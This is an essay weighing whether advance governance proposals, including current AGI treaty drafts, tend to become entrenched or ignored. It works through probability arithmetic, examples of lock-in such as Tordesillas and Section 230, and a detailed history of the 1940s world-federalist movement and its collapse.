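# Are early governance proposals more often entrenched or ignored?

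## The question and how to measure an answer

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is still the basic law on what states may do in space, although diplomats finished it more than two years before anyone walked on the Moon. The constitutions for a world government that scholars and campaigners wrote in the 1940s never took effect, and hardly anyone remembers them.

Both are advance governance proposals, meaning specific plans for rules or institutions published before the situation they would govern has arrived. One worry is that such plans become lasting rules while they are still immature. The opposite view is that almost all of them are ignored and so have little effect, good or bad.

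Researchers who study advanced AI now have a practical reason to ask which view is right. Some write plans for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some also expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses decades of technical progress into a few years. Forethought, a research organisation that works on this transition, considers such an explosion more likely than not this century, and its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that it may well begin within a decade. If so, people will have to write some of the rules for that period early, when they know little about the conditions in which the rules will apply.

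A draft treaty from January 2026 shows the difficulty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a new international organisation with nine founding states, gives the United States 52% of the votes, and calls for definitive arrangements no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought describes the specifics as "almost certainly off-base", but published them because some event might suddenly change political sentiment, and leaders might then set up such a project quickly. That scenario is the best reason to publish, but also the best reason to hold back, because a crude draft is most likely to become the permanent text when leaders are in a rush.

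Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. Ball's big concern was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement while trying to avoid one. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, expects policy on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) to become viable only after companies have deployed AGI. If Leicht is right, a detailed treaty draft from 2026 has little chance of adoption, whatever its quality.

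### What can happen to a proposal

A proposal is ignored if no body with authority ever adopts it and it has no traceable effect on what such bodies do adopt. Adoption means becoming law, treaty, official policy or binding company policy. The world constitutions of the 1940s are the obvious candidates. This definition misses some influence, because ideas also travel through teaching and conversation and leave no record, so any count of ignored proposals will probably be somewhat too high.

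Partial survival means that a proposal is rejected as a whole but some of its wording, mechanisms or assumptions pass into later rules. For example, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed at the United Nations, but international inspection of nuclear sites later became normal practice.

Governments adopt some proposals and later drop them. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Other rules stay formally in force but constrain nobody. The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes close to this. It entered into force in 1984, but no state that has made a soft landing on the Moon has ratified it.

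An entrenched rule is one that a body with authority adopted, that still shapes decisions years later, and that is hard to change even when many people would prefer something else. Section 230, the 1996 American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, is a fair example. Forethought lists it and the internet's basic communication protocols among the early decisions that still shape the internet. Politicians in both American parties have attacked Section 230 for years but have not repealed it.

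The last condition in that definition, the difficulty of change, is easy to forget when counting. A treaty may last sixty years because it is hard to amend or because most governments are content with it. Critics of early proposals fear only the first. Survival figures usually count both cases together, so they are an upper limit on entrenchment.

Classifying a rule by its formal status or wording alone can also greatly understate its effect. In 1996 the US Congress barred the country's public health agency from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The provision did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Institutions took the provision as a signal to withdraw, and did so without any enforcement.

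### From publication to persistence

A proposal passes through roughly five stages on its way to entrenchment: publication, attention, institutional uptake, adoption and persistence. Institutional uptake means that an organisation with authority, staff or drafting power takes over the proposal as its own work. It is the least visible stage and probably the one that outside authors neglect most. Forethought explicitly treats this stage as part of its job. Its *Research on how to navigate the transition* describes an effort to get research implemented by "finding and empowering specific people" to take it forward.

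A group of recent American state laws and bills shows how the stages work and how loosely they can connect. By June 2026, The Regulatory Review reports, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. Oklahoma's lower house had passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, and five more states had bills pending. Three of those five, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri, had copied Utah's definitions and its list of 11 kinds of non-human entity. Washington's sponsor was reacting to a local ballot initiative that gave a river legal rights, and the bill listed AI alongside weather and atmospheric gases.

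So a proposal can be taken up without much public attention. In most of these states, legislators never debated AI consciousness on its own terms. A sponsor needed a text and used one that was available.

A proposal can get attention and even broad approval without being adopted. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study on the future of AI governance in Europe, in which a panel of experts answered successive rounds of questions. Most of the experts considered it highly desirable to have robust global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but they rated the probability considerably lower than the desirability.

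Persistence depends on what happens after adoption. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980, in a passage that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes, that freedom of choice is greatest when a technique first appears and then vanishes as choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". How far that holds for rules as well as machines has to be tested case by case, over time, with evidence of use as well as of legal force. Both kinds of evidence exist for the Outer Space Treaty. It entered into force on 10 October 1967, according to *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020) by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs. In June 2026 delegates were still meeting in Vienna to discuss how to implement its Article XI, on sharing information about space activities, according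 to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). The state laws on AI personhood are too recent to judge. None of them has a sunset clause, which would make it expire unless legislators renewed it, but the oldest dates only from 2022.

### Why both views can be right

A rule cannot become entrenched unless somebody adopts it first. The probability of entrenchment is therefore a product:

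P(entrenched) = P(adopted) × P(persists given adopted)

Here, a rule "persists" only if it still shapes decisions and is hard to change. A rule that remains on paper but is no longer followed does not count. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Stage reached | Proposals left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1,000 | – |
| Attention from decision-makers | 200 | 20% |
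| Institutional uptake | 50 | 25% |
| Adoption | 20 | 40% |
| Persistence | 16 | 80% |

In this example P(adopted) is 0.02 and P(persists given adopted) is 0.8, so P(entrenched) is 0.016. Four out of five adopted proposals last, but more than 98% of the thousand published proposals never become entrenched. A historian who works backwards from the rules now in force will find early choices everywhere, while someone who starts from old policy reports will find almost none that mattered. Both observations are true, but each person may well draw the wrong general conclusion.

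The share of proposals that become entrenched cannot exceed the share that are adopted, however long adopted rules last. If only one proposal in fifty is adopted, evidence that adopted rules persist cannot show on its own that proposals usually become entrenched. Some unadopted proposals survive in part, so they do not count as ignored. If 30 of the 980 unadopted proposals in the table had left traces in later rules, for example, 950 would count as ignored.

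The adoption rate depends heavily on which proposals are counted. A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that have a given outcome. By June 2026, three of the nine states with AI personhood measures had enacted them. Each of those measures already had a legislator behind it, so this rate of one in three describes proposals that have passed the stage of uptake. It is very little help in estimating the prospects of a paper on a think tank's website. In the invented table, counting only proposals that have passed the uptake stage raises the adoption rate from 2% to 40%.

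The answer also depends on when the proposals are counted. When the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the US government should sell rights to radio frequencies instead of handing them out, regulators treated the idea as a joke. In 1975, his proposal would still have counted as ignored. The first American spectrum auction, in 1994, raised more than $600 million, and later ones have raised tens of billions, as Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) recounts. Any recent set of proposals will include some that seem ignored but will be adopted later, though nobody can say in advance which.

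### Frequency, harm and the unit of analysis

People who argue about early proposals often treat three separate questions as one. The most basic is whether more proposals end up entrenched or ignored. If we have data, we can answer it using the product above.

The less common outcome can still do more harm overall. In the invented example, 950 proposals are ignored and 16 become entrenched, so the two outcomes would do equal total harm if the average entrenched proposal did about 59 times as much damage as the average ignored one. That multiple is high but possible, since most ignored proposals do no harm, while a single bad rule in the wrong place can last for decades. However, many entrenched rules are good, which lowers the average harm from entrenchment.

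Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that governments may lock in poor rules if they act too early and may lose the chance to govern at all if they act too late. It proposes building regulators' expertise and access to information now and postponing most restrictions. This lowers the risk of bad early rules but assumes that the important decisions can wait.

Forethought gives a reason to doubt that all of them can. Suppose that two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources, that the loser ends up with 1, and that each power values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. The gamble is worth only as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), whereas an agreement to split the total evenly would guarantee each of them 5,000. But once one side knows that it will win, it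 has no reason to sign. In this case, the harm comes from everybody ignoring a proposal until it is too late.

The same paper gives a case on the other side. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and much of the wealth ended up with a small group of insiders. Together, the two examples suggest that the harm depends heavily on whether a mistake can be corrected later and whether the opportunity will still exist. Counting how many proposals were entrenched or ignored does not measure either factor.

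The answer also depends on what one counts. The chance that a particular proposal becomes entrenched may be tiny while the chance that some early proposal shapes the whole field is large. If 50 proposals each have the 1.6% chance from the table and their fates are independent, the probability that at least one becomes entrenched is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%. If they compete for a single place, so that at most one can win, the individual chances add up to 80%.

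Real proposals are seldom independent. Drafters copy one another, as the bills that reuse Utah's definitions show, so one early text can spread through a field while most of its rivals vanish. Competing plans can also come to share the same assumptions, in which case it hardly matters which plan wins. For a researcher deciding whether to publish one more draft treaty, the relevant measure is how much that draft would change the outcome, which is usually little. A government choosing the first text in an empty field is much more likely to affect the outcome.

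## The case that early proposals become entrenched

People who expect early proposals to stick are usually thinking of a field that has no rules yet. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had negotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the new lands, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. The treaty put the eastern part of what is now Brazil on Portugal's side of the line, which is partly why Brazilians still speak Portuguese.

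The general argument behind such examples has four premises:

1. Governments and companies make the big decisions about a new technology in haste.
2. People in haste use whatever drafts and vocabulary already exist.
3. Whatever they adopt first becomes the precedent for later decisions.
4. Changing it later requires the agreement of people who gain from it.

If all four are true, a text written early and in ignorance may govern a technology for decades. Ball warned about this path dependence.

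### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but know too little about its effects to say which controls it needs. By the time the effects are obvious, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, a city could have planned its streets differently at little cost, but hardly anyone foresaw the traffic. Now that the traffic is obvious, the city would have to rebuild streets that are already in use.

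*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and adds that the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. For example, closing borders in a pandemic works best before the disease has spread, when officials also know least about it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) treats AI as an extreme case among emerging technologies, because AI "is a technology which can misuse itself".

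The Collingridge dilemma explains why early rules tend to be poorly informed and why people write them anyway. It does not show that the rules will last, because Collingridge was writing about how technologies become hard to change. A rule becomes hard to change in the same way only if people build around it. Internet companies, for example, have designed whole businesses around Section 230.

When nobody builds around a rule, the technology may outgrow it. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which the US Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The act was an early rule for a fast-moving technology, as the argument requires, but it ended up having almost no effect.

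### Haste and borrowed texts

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would not think any faster, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the scenario to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

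Past decisions about dangerous technologies were usually slower than that. One reader gave examples in a comment on Soares's *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), an essay on AI and the long-term future. Strategists worked out most of the ideas behind nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers turned them into an agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a convention against biological weapons in August 1968, and governments signed it in 1972. New START, a later nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. Even two years, which is quick for diplomacy, leaves plenty of time to improve or reject a bad draft.

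So haste in governing new technologies is most likely after a shock and is not the general rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article sceptical of special statutes for new technologies, describes a recurring cycle in which "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate." It also argues that long-standing general law, such as property rights and criminal penalties, is as ready for today's technological change as it was for yesterday's. If politicians agree, they may hurriedly turn to an old law instead of a new draft.

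Some people who want to influence the transition to advanced AI recommend writing "seed documents" now, meaning principles, frameworks and treaty language that others can borrow later. They expect the people in power to be confused, short of time and busy with their rivals, so an outsider with no seat at the negotiations could still supply the wording. Even if nobody copies a seed document, it might serve as a focal point, an option that negotiators settle on because each expects the others to accept it. They also suggest starting with outcomes that almost everyone wants to rule out, such as an immortal dictator, since people are unlikely to later regret ruling them out.

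The negotiators at Tordesillas borrowed the idea of a dividing line in the Atlantic from Pope Alexander VI, who had drawn one in 1493, but they moved it further west. Some American legislators similarly copied Utah's definitions of AI personhood.

Advocates of seed documents also point to Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and wrote a book proposing better care for wounded soldiers. A Geneva charity took up his proposals, and a committee of five organised an international conference that led to the first Geneva Convention in 1864. This is a good example of an outsider's draft becoming law, but not of borrowing under pressure, because the process took five years and depended on a committee that adopted the proposals as its own work.

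The US Constitution is a weaker example. The framers drew on earlier writers such as John Locke, but Locke had not written a draft for them to copy. The Federalist Papers, sometimes listed as another influence, came out after the framers had finished the text and were written to win support for ratifying it.

When several drafts are available, the one with a powerful sponsor has a large advantage. Four governments met at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 to plan the United Nations, and each brought a plan. The American plan became the basis for the work because it was more detailed and already had the form of a constitution, which supports the idea that negotiators like a finished text. However, it also came from the most powerful government at the talks, so its selection is poor evidence that negotiators would have used an equally polished text by a private author.

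### When vocabulary binds

The best-known example of early influence in AI is a book, *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dangers of AI far more capable than people. MacAskill attended the seminars for the book in 2012 and 2013. He told 80,000 Hours that he found them frustrating at the time, because the work seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and unlikely to have much impact. He now thinks he was wrong and that the ideas have been enormously influential, although most people who use them don't know where they came from. He gives this as one reason he works on other neglected questions about advanced AI.

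The story is more persuasive than the usual success story because MacAskill had expected the opposite, but it does not describe an entrenched proposal. *Superintelligence* mainly analyzed a problem, and no government adopted it as a set of rules. People can stop using its concepts whenever they find better ones, without amending a law. If most people have forgotten the source, it is also hard to check how much of the later debate would have happened without the book.

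Early proposals can also make entrenchment less likely by influencing people's ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on early plans to control nuclear technology and reports Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion that failed radical proposals can still widen the range of AI governance that people can imagine. A decision-maker who has heard of more options is less likely to be stuck with the first one.

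Vocabulary becomes much harder to change once it is in a statute. The European Union's AI Act lets officials update many of its annexes and procedures but, as Winter and Bullock point out, not its core definitions. Some of its duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The regulator, the European AI Office, has wide discretion over which models belong in that category, but it cannot decide to regulate the companies that build them instead. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has made a new one, with the full set of obligations, or only a new version of the old one. This early choice of words meets most of the definition of entrenchment, although the Act is too new to show how long the problem will last.

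California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that seemed reasonable when legislators passed it in the summer of 2024. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, changing the threshold would have required new legislation.

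Whoever supplies the first vocabulary may therefore gain a lasting advantage, but only if that vocabulary gets into law. This is one reason to study early debates such as the US Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines how companies can shape such debates because they know more about the technology and can influence which assumptions seem natural. They can also lobby and fund academic research. An outside author with a good draft has to compete with all of this.

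### Precedents and the people who defend them

In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some opportunities to address a problem close early, even when the problem arrives late. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with almost no change. Rules on asteroid mining could then become a precedent for resources much further away. They also argue that the written standards AI companies set for how today's models should behave could carry over to superintelligent advisers, and so influence what governments decide.

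*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* goes further, arguing that even a global commitment to a minimal set of norms could lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. A group might first secure its hold on power and fix particular laws or values only later. On this view, lock-in does not require a grand plan, and the point of no return may pass before anyone can make a political order permanent.

The people harmed by a bad precedent are often not the ones who set it. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, warns that governance arrangements are hard to reverse once established, and that others are building the arrangements for advanced AI without substantial African input. African countries could then depend on foreign rules as well as foreign technology.

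These are mostly forecasts, and the historical cases behind them are less clear than they look. England and France, for example, never accepted the division made by the Treaty of Tordesillas, and Portuguese settlers moved far beyond its line. In 1750 Spain and Portugal agreed on new borders that largely followed actual occupation. The rule eroded, but some of its consequences lasted. Brazilians speak Portuguese because Portugal colonised the country, and that no longer depends on the treaty. Such lasting consequences are a reason to take care over early decisions, but they are not evidence that early rules are hard to repeal.

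The premise about agreement is the most convincing of the four. In the earlier example of two great powers, the side that knows it will win has no reason to sign. Forethought describes the same pattern within countries. Today almost all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. When it becomes clearer which people could do so, they will have a motive and the means to block new limits.

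But powerful parties can also break rules they dislike. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier agreements throughout history. If that is right, the eventual winners will tend to keep early rules that favour them and discard those that restrain them. Power-sharing treaties would be especially vulnerable, since they are the agreements a winner would most like to abandon.

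Inertia can keep a rule in place even when nobody gains much from it. In 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Winter and Bullock use this figure to argue against a proposed ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban after passing it. The Senate removed the ban from a larger bill in 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

However, the same inertia makes new proposals hard to adopt. If changing a law is so difficult that bad rules survive for decades, most proposals for new laws will fail. The strongest evidence that adopted rules persist is therefore also evidence that adoption is rare. This problem is avoidable only where the obstacles fall briefly, perhaps after a disaster, and then return. A proposal can then pass easily and be hard to repeal afterwards.

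### Act now or hold back

People who accept these premises disagree about what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that work should begin now, because treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate and they doubt that superintelligence would speed this up much. They would still leave some problems for later. Nanotechnology, for example, will probably arrive late in the process, so they see limited value in preparing for it now beyond developing some expertise.

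Soares draws the opposite lesson, arguing that it would be as tragic for any modern society to lock in its moral views as it would have been for the Romans to do so 2,000 years ago. He wants humanity to end the immediate danger from AI, and the time pressure that comes with it, before making any lasting decisions about the future. He urges restraint about the content of long-term rules, but he thinks inaction would end in disaster.

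The disagreement is about whether people can remove the time pressure. If they can, waiting is clearly better, because they will know more later. If they cannot, a careful author who waits only leaves the drafting to less careful ones. Having no drafts ready is risky, because Soares's own plan depends on somebody first making the world safe enough to wait, and he says that by far the most likely outcome is that people fail to align AI and destroy themselves.

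Another argument for waiting does not depend on lock-in. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, from February 2026, recommends that researchers postpone many questions about the later stages of the transition, including space governance and the welfare of AI systems. Its rough estimate is that AI will make research on strategy 100 times more productive in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. If that is right, most of what people write today about those later stages would hardly matter.

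A commenter replied that uncertainty weakens this argument a good deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do so much work on a question that today's effort loses more than 99% of its value, and that otherwise nobody will do any extra work. Today's effort then keeps about half its value (0.5 × 1 plus 0.5 × less than 0.01). If the chance of later AI help is 90%, it keeps about a tenth. This is a reason to do less early work on such questions, but not to abandon them. Another commenter thought that some work on AI welfare should happen now "to avoid locking in bad norms". Fear of entrenchment can therefore also be a reason to propose something early, in the hope of keeping out a worse proposal.

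### Building capacity instead of rules

Winter and Bullock worry that premature rules will be hard to undo, writing that regulatory regimes "tend to be much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". In a Lawfare podcast episode about their essay, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed how governments could avoid "locking in premature substantive rules" without leaving everything to the market. Winter and Bullock propose building regulators' capacity before writing substantive rules. This work has to start before anyone knows which rules are needed, because hiring experts and setting up tests of AI models takes years.

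In a related proposal, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that most work on AI governance is about which rules to have, and that law also has to create the machinery for producing and applying them. Her examples include registers of the most capable models and a system for registering and identifying autonomous AI agents.

Both replies reduce the danger that a detailed early rule will turn out to be wrong, but registers and agencies can become entrenched too. A register needs a definition of what must be registered, and an agency acquires staff, a budget and supporters. Winter and Bullock recognise a version of this objection, admitting they cannot promise that officials with new powers won't look for reasons to use them. They rely on elected politicians to keep the agencies in check.

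Another approach is to make the rules easier to leave. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and Forethought thinks the review clause may have made the treaty possible. In its paper on early agreements, Forethought also suggests that people should be able to commit only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and that some later authority could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. For space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest rules that take effect only on a trigger, for instance once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

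These devices have drawbacks. If both sides know that a treaty will expire soon, they may race to be in the stronger position when they renegotiate, and the treaty may collapse even earlier. A party that has become much more powerful in the meantime will also demand better terms. Power-sharing agreements are useful mainly because they are hard to change, so an expiry date makes more sense for a technical threshold, such as the cost of training a model, than for a promise that protects the weaker side.

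### How the examples were chosen

People cite Dunant, Bostrom and the designers of the early internet in this debate because their work turned out to matter. A list of such successes has the same bias as a history that works backwards from current rules. It cannot show how often early work has a large influence, or whether the successes shared anything that the failures lacked.

When people argue from memory, it is hard to avoid selecting for successes. MacAskill's recollection of the seminars is interesting because the book succeeded, and a participant in a seminar that led nowhere would have little reason to mention it in an interview. A fairer test would take all the proposals from one period, including forgotten ones, and trace what became of each.

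## The case that early proposals are ignored: plans for the world after 1945

The 1940s are a good period for such a test because writers, lawyers and officials produced many plans for the postwar world, and enough time has passed to see what became of them. One of the more cautious plans became the Charter of the United Nations. The most ambitious ones called for a world government. Albert Einstein and at least a fifth of the US House of Representatives supported them, but governments adopted none of them.

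Governments could ignore most early proposals even if the proposals were good. Ministers and legislators can deal with only a few large questions at a time, and they give priority to those with a deadline or angry voters, which a problem that has not arrived yet lacks. There are also far more proposals than chances to adopt one. When the problem arrives, it usually differs from what the early proposals described, so officials write a new text instead of searching for an old one.

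### Leicht on superintelligence

Leicht makes a version of this argument when he says that policy on superintelligence has to wait for AGI. He thinks that until human-level AI is in wide use, too few voters will care about AI for politicians to consider measures on the necessary scale. It is also unclear how AI will get from human level to superintelligence, what risks the later systems will pose and what governments will be able to do about them. In his view, the detailed proposals so far were easy to misinterpret and mostly turned out not to apply.

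He still thinks policy matters. He compares the period between AGI and superintelligence to the moment when engineers pour the concrete for a dam. His example is Italy's Vajont Dam, where engineers under economic pressure ignored warning signs in the 1960s and thousands of people died. For now, he advises preparing the politics by softening the coming job losses, giving more countries access to advanced AI so that fewer feel threatened, and making sure that governments understand the technology. He favours acting early on jobs, because sound proposals made first can head off worse ones. So he objects only to early plans for problems that politicians cannot yet recognise.

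The argument assumes that AGI will arrive some time, probably years, before superintelligence, and Leicht says it does not apply if a rapid intelligence explosion is coming. It also assumes that drastic proposals become viable once the public cares. The world-government movement is a good test of that second assumption, because the bombing of Hiroshima made its subject urgent almost overnight.

### Four blueprints

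Supporters of a world government called themselves federalists, and they blamed war on the way countries were organised. The members of a league are governments, so it can enforce a decision against one of them only by coercing a whole country. In a federation, laws apply directly to individuals, so a court can try a minister who breaks them without a war. The thirteen American states had moved from a league to a federation with the Constitution of 1787, and the federalists wanted the world to do the same.

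Clarence Streit's *Union Now* (1939) proposed a union that would start with fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain, France and Canada. They would share a government and citizenship, a defence force, a free-trade area, a currency and a postal and communications system, and would run their other affairs separately. Other countries could join once they became democracies, until the union covered the world. The Spectator (1939) reported that Streit had allocated 126 lower-house seats to the United States and 2 to New Zealand, based on population, and 8 upper-house seats to the United States, 4 each to Britain and France, and 2 to every other state.

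Streit believed that the dictatorships would have no hope of defeating such a bloc. Germany invaded Poland that September, and by the end of June 1940 it had occupied all or part of five of the fifteen proposed founding countries. The war had made the plan obsolete in little more than a year, much as Leicht would expect.

Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), an international best-seller, argued that national sovereignty itself caused war. According to Yoder's *The United World Federalists*, Reves thought the new United Nations was, if anything, a half step in the wrong direction, because its assembly represented sovereign states and its most powerful members could veto decisions. The book is mostly a polemic, and much less of a blueprint than the other three.

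At the University of Chicago, a committee of eleven, mostly academics, worked on a detailed draft constitution for the world from November 1945 to July 1947. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) provided for a Federal Convention with one delegate for every million people, which would have meant more than 2,000 delegates. The convention would meet for thirty days every third year and divide into nine regional colleges. It would elect nine councillors from each region and 18 more from anywhere, for a legislature of 99. A president would serve a single six-year term, and no two presidents in a row could come from the same region. A former president would have to wait nine years before becoming Tribune of the People, an official who would defend human rights in court.

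The Chicago government would have had the power to tax, issue money, regulate trade, approve or reject laws on migration, and control the world's armed forces. The Chicago group thought that a government with power only over security would be a police state, and that peace required justice. Others, whom the movement called minimalists, wanted to transfer only the powers needed to prevent war.

The most careful minimalist plan was *World Peace through World Law* (1958) by Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor of international law. Their rewritten UN Charter would abolish national armies over ten years, leaving only a World Peace Force, and replace the Security Council with an Executive Council without a veto. In the General Assembly, the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India would have 30 votes each, middle-sized powers such as Britain would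 have 16, and so on down to 1 for the smallest states, for a total of 625 (Baratta 2004, *The Politics of World Federation*). A new 15-member tribunal could recommend solutions to political disputes, and its recommendations would become binding if four-fifths of the Assembly agreed.

In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Baratta admires the book but says it came very late. By 1958 the movement had lost more than half of its American members, so the most practical text appeared when few people were left to campaign for it.

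### Members, votes and sponsors

The largest American organisation, the United World Federalists, formed in February 1947 from five smaller groups with about 18,000 members in total. Two years later it had 720 local chapters and, by different estimates, between 45,000 and nearly 50,000 members. Baratta puts the movement's worldwide membership in 1950 at 151,000, in 73 organisations across 22 countries.

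Public opinion seemed favourable too. Yoder reports that in a 1946 Gallup poll, 52% of Americans favoured replacing national armed forces with an international police force and 24% opposed it. In a referendum held with the 1948 presidential election, Connecticut's voters backed the federalist position by 130,548 to 11,467, a majority of 92%. But nearly 900,000 people in the state voted for a president that day, so most of them either skipped the question or never saw it. Voters could also express support without giving anything up, because nobody had yet asked them to accept a foreign majority in a world parliament.

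Many state legislatures also passed resolutions asking the federal government to support a world federation. By 1948 Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer who lobbied more or less alone, had persuaded 16 of them to do so. PeaceVoice's *The U.S. Campaign for Democratic World Federation* (2022) gives a total of 23. Wofford and Daley (2014), in *JFK, One World or None*, write that more than half of the state legislatures passed some such resolution between 1941 and 1951. Wofford had founded the movement's student wing, so he knew its history well but was hardly neutral.

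The totals probably differ because the resolutions had different aims. The one in Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1943* (1943) called on Congress to approve the principle of world federation. Six states went further in 1949 and formally applied for a convention to amend the US Constitution. Federalists then tried to get Massachusetts to join them, and testified at a six-hour hearing there, according to The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill*.

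The high point in Congress was House Concurrent Resolution 64, introduced in June 1949. It declared that a fundamental aim of American foreign policy should be to develop the United Nations into a world federation with limited powers. Wofford and Daley count 91 sponsors in the House and 21 in the Senate, while Baratta gives 111 for the House and Yoder 22 for the Senate, perhaps because some members added their names later. By any of these counts, more than a fifth of each chamber sponsored the resolution. The sponsors included two future presidents, John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford.

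Even if the resolution had passed, it would only have expressed the "sense of the Congress". It would not have transferred power to any world body, and the State Department could have kept its existing policy. Counting sponsors therefore overstates how close the United States came to joining a world government.

### Hearings and collapse

Congress held hearings on the proposals. *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950) records two days of hearings by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in October 1949, and a Senate subcommittee followed with longer ones from 2 to 20 February 1950. *Time* reported that the senators heard eight plans. Streit's followers wanted a union of the Atlantic democracies, and the United World Federalists wanted to transform the United Nations. The editor of the journal *Foreign Affairs* suggested that loyal UN members work around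 the Soviet veto. The bridge player Ely Culbertson proposed an international force drawn mainly from small nations.

John Hickerson, an Assistant Secretary of State, then asked the senators how far Americans would go in changing their own form of government, and whether they would accept a common currency, common taxes and a parliament in which their representatives were a minority. He argued that a federation could make the Western countries weaker and more divided, and that the United States was already building closer ties through the Atlantic alliance, aid to Europe and the UN. According to Time, the senators began to feel like home builders "who had listened to too many architects". They limited witnesses to five minutes each and signalled that they would settle for a resolution supporting the United Nations as it was.

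Scarce attention only partly explains why the plans failed. The number of competing plans clearly wore the senators out, but they had spent more than two weeks on the subject. The government objected to the substance of the plans, and better publicity would not have changed that.

The political climate was also changing fast. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A week after the Senate hearings opened, Senator Joseph McCarthy gave the speech that launched his campaign against alleged communists, and the Korean War began in June 1950. British federalists had planned an unofficial "peoples' convention" in Geneva for that December, but the war ended the plan. Patriotic societies told the Senate that the United World Federalists were subversive. In 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funds for any organisation that promoted world government.

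State legislatures began to withdraw their support. Maryland repealed both the 1943 resolution and another from 1949 (Maryland State Archives, *Session Laws, 1951*, 1951). In North Carolina, where Humber had begun, a state senator urged the legislature in January 1953 to do the same. The United World Federalists' membership fell from about 40,000 in 1951 to 17,000 five years later, and their annual income from more than $180,000 to about $65,000. Cord Meyer, their first president, left to join the CIA.

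Yoder blames the federalists for much of this. When opponents called them disloyal, they responded by stressing their anti-communism, and in 1951 they accepted the idea of a federation without the Soviet Union. Yoder thinks they gave up the one idea that made them different. Norman Cousins, a later president of the organisation, agreed that it was strongest when its message was purest.

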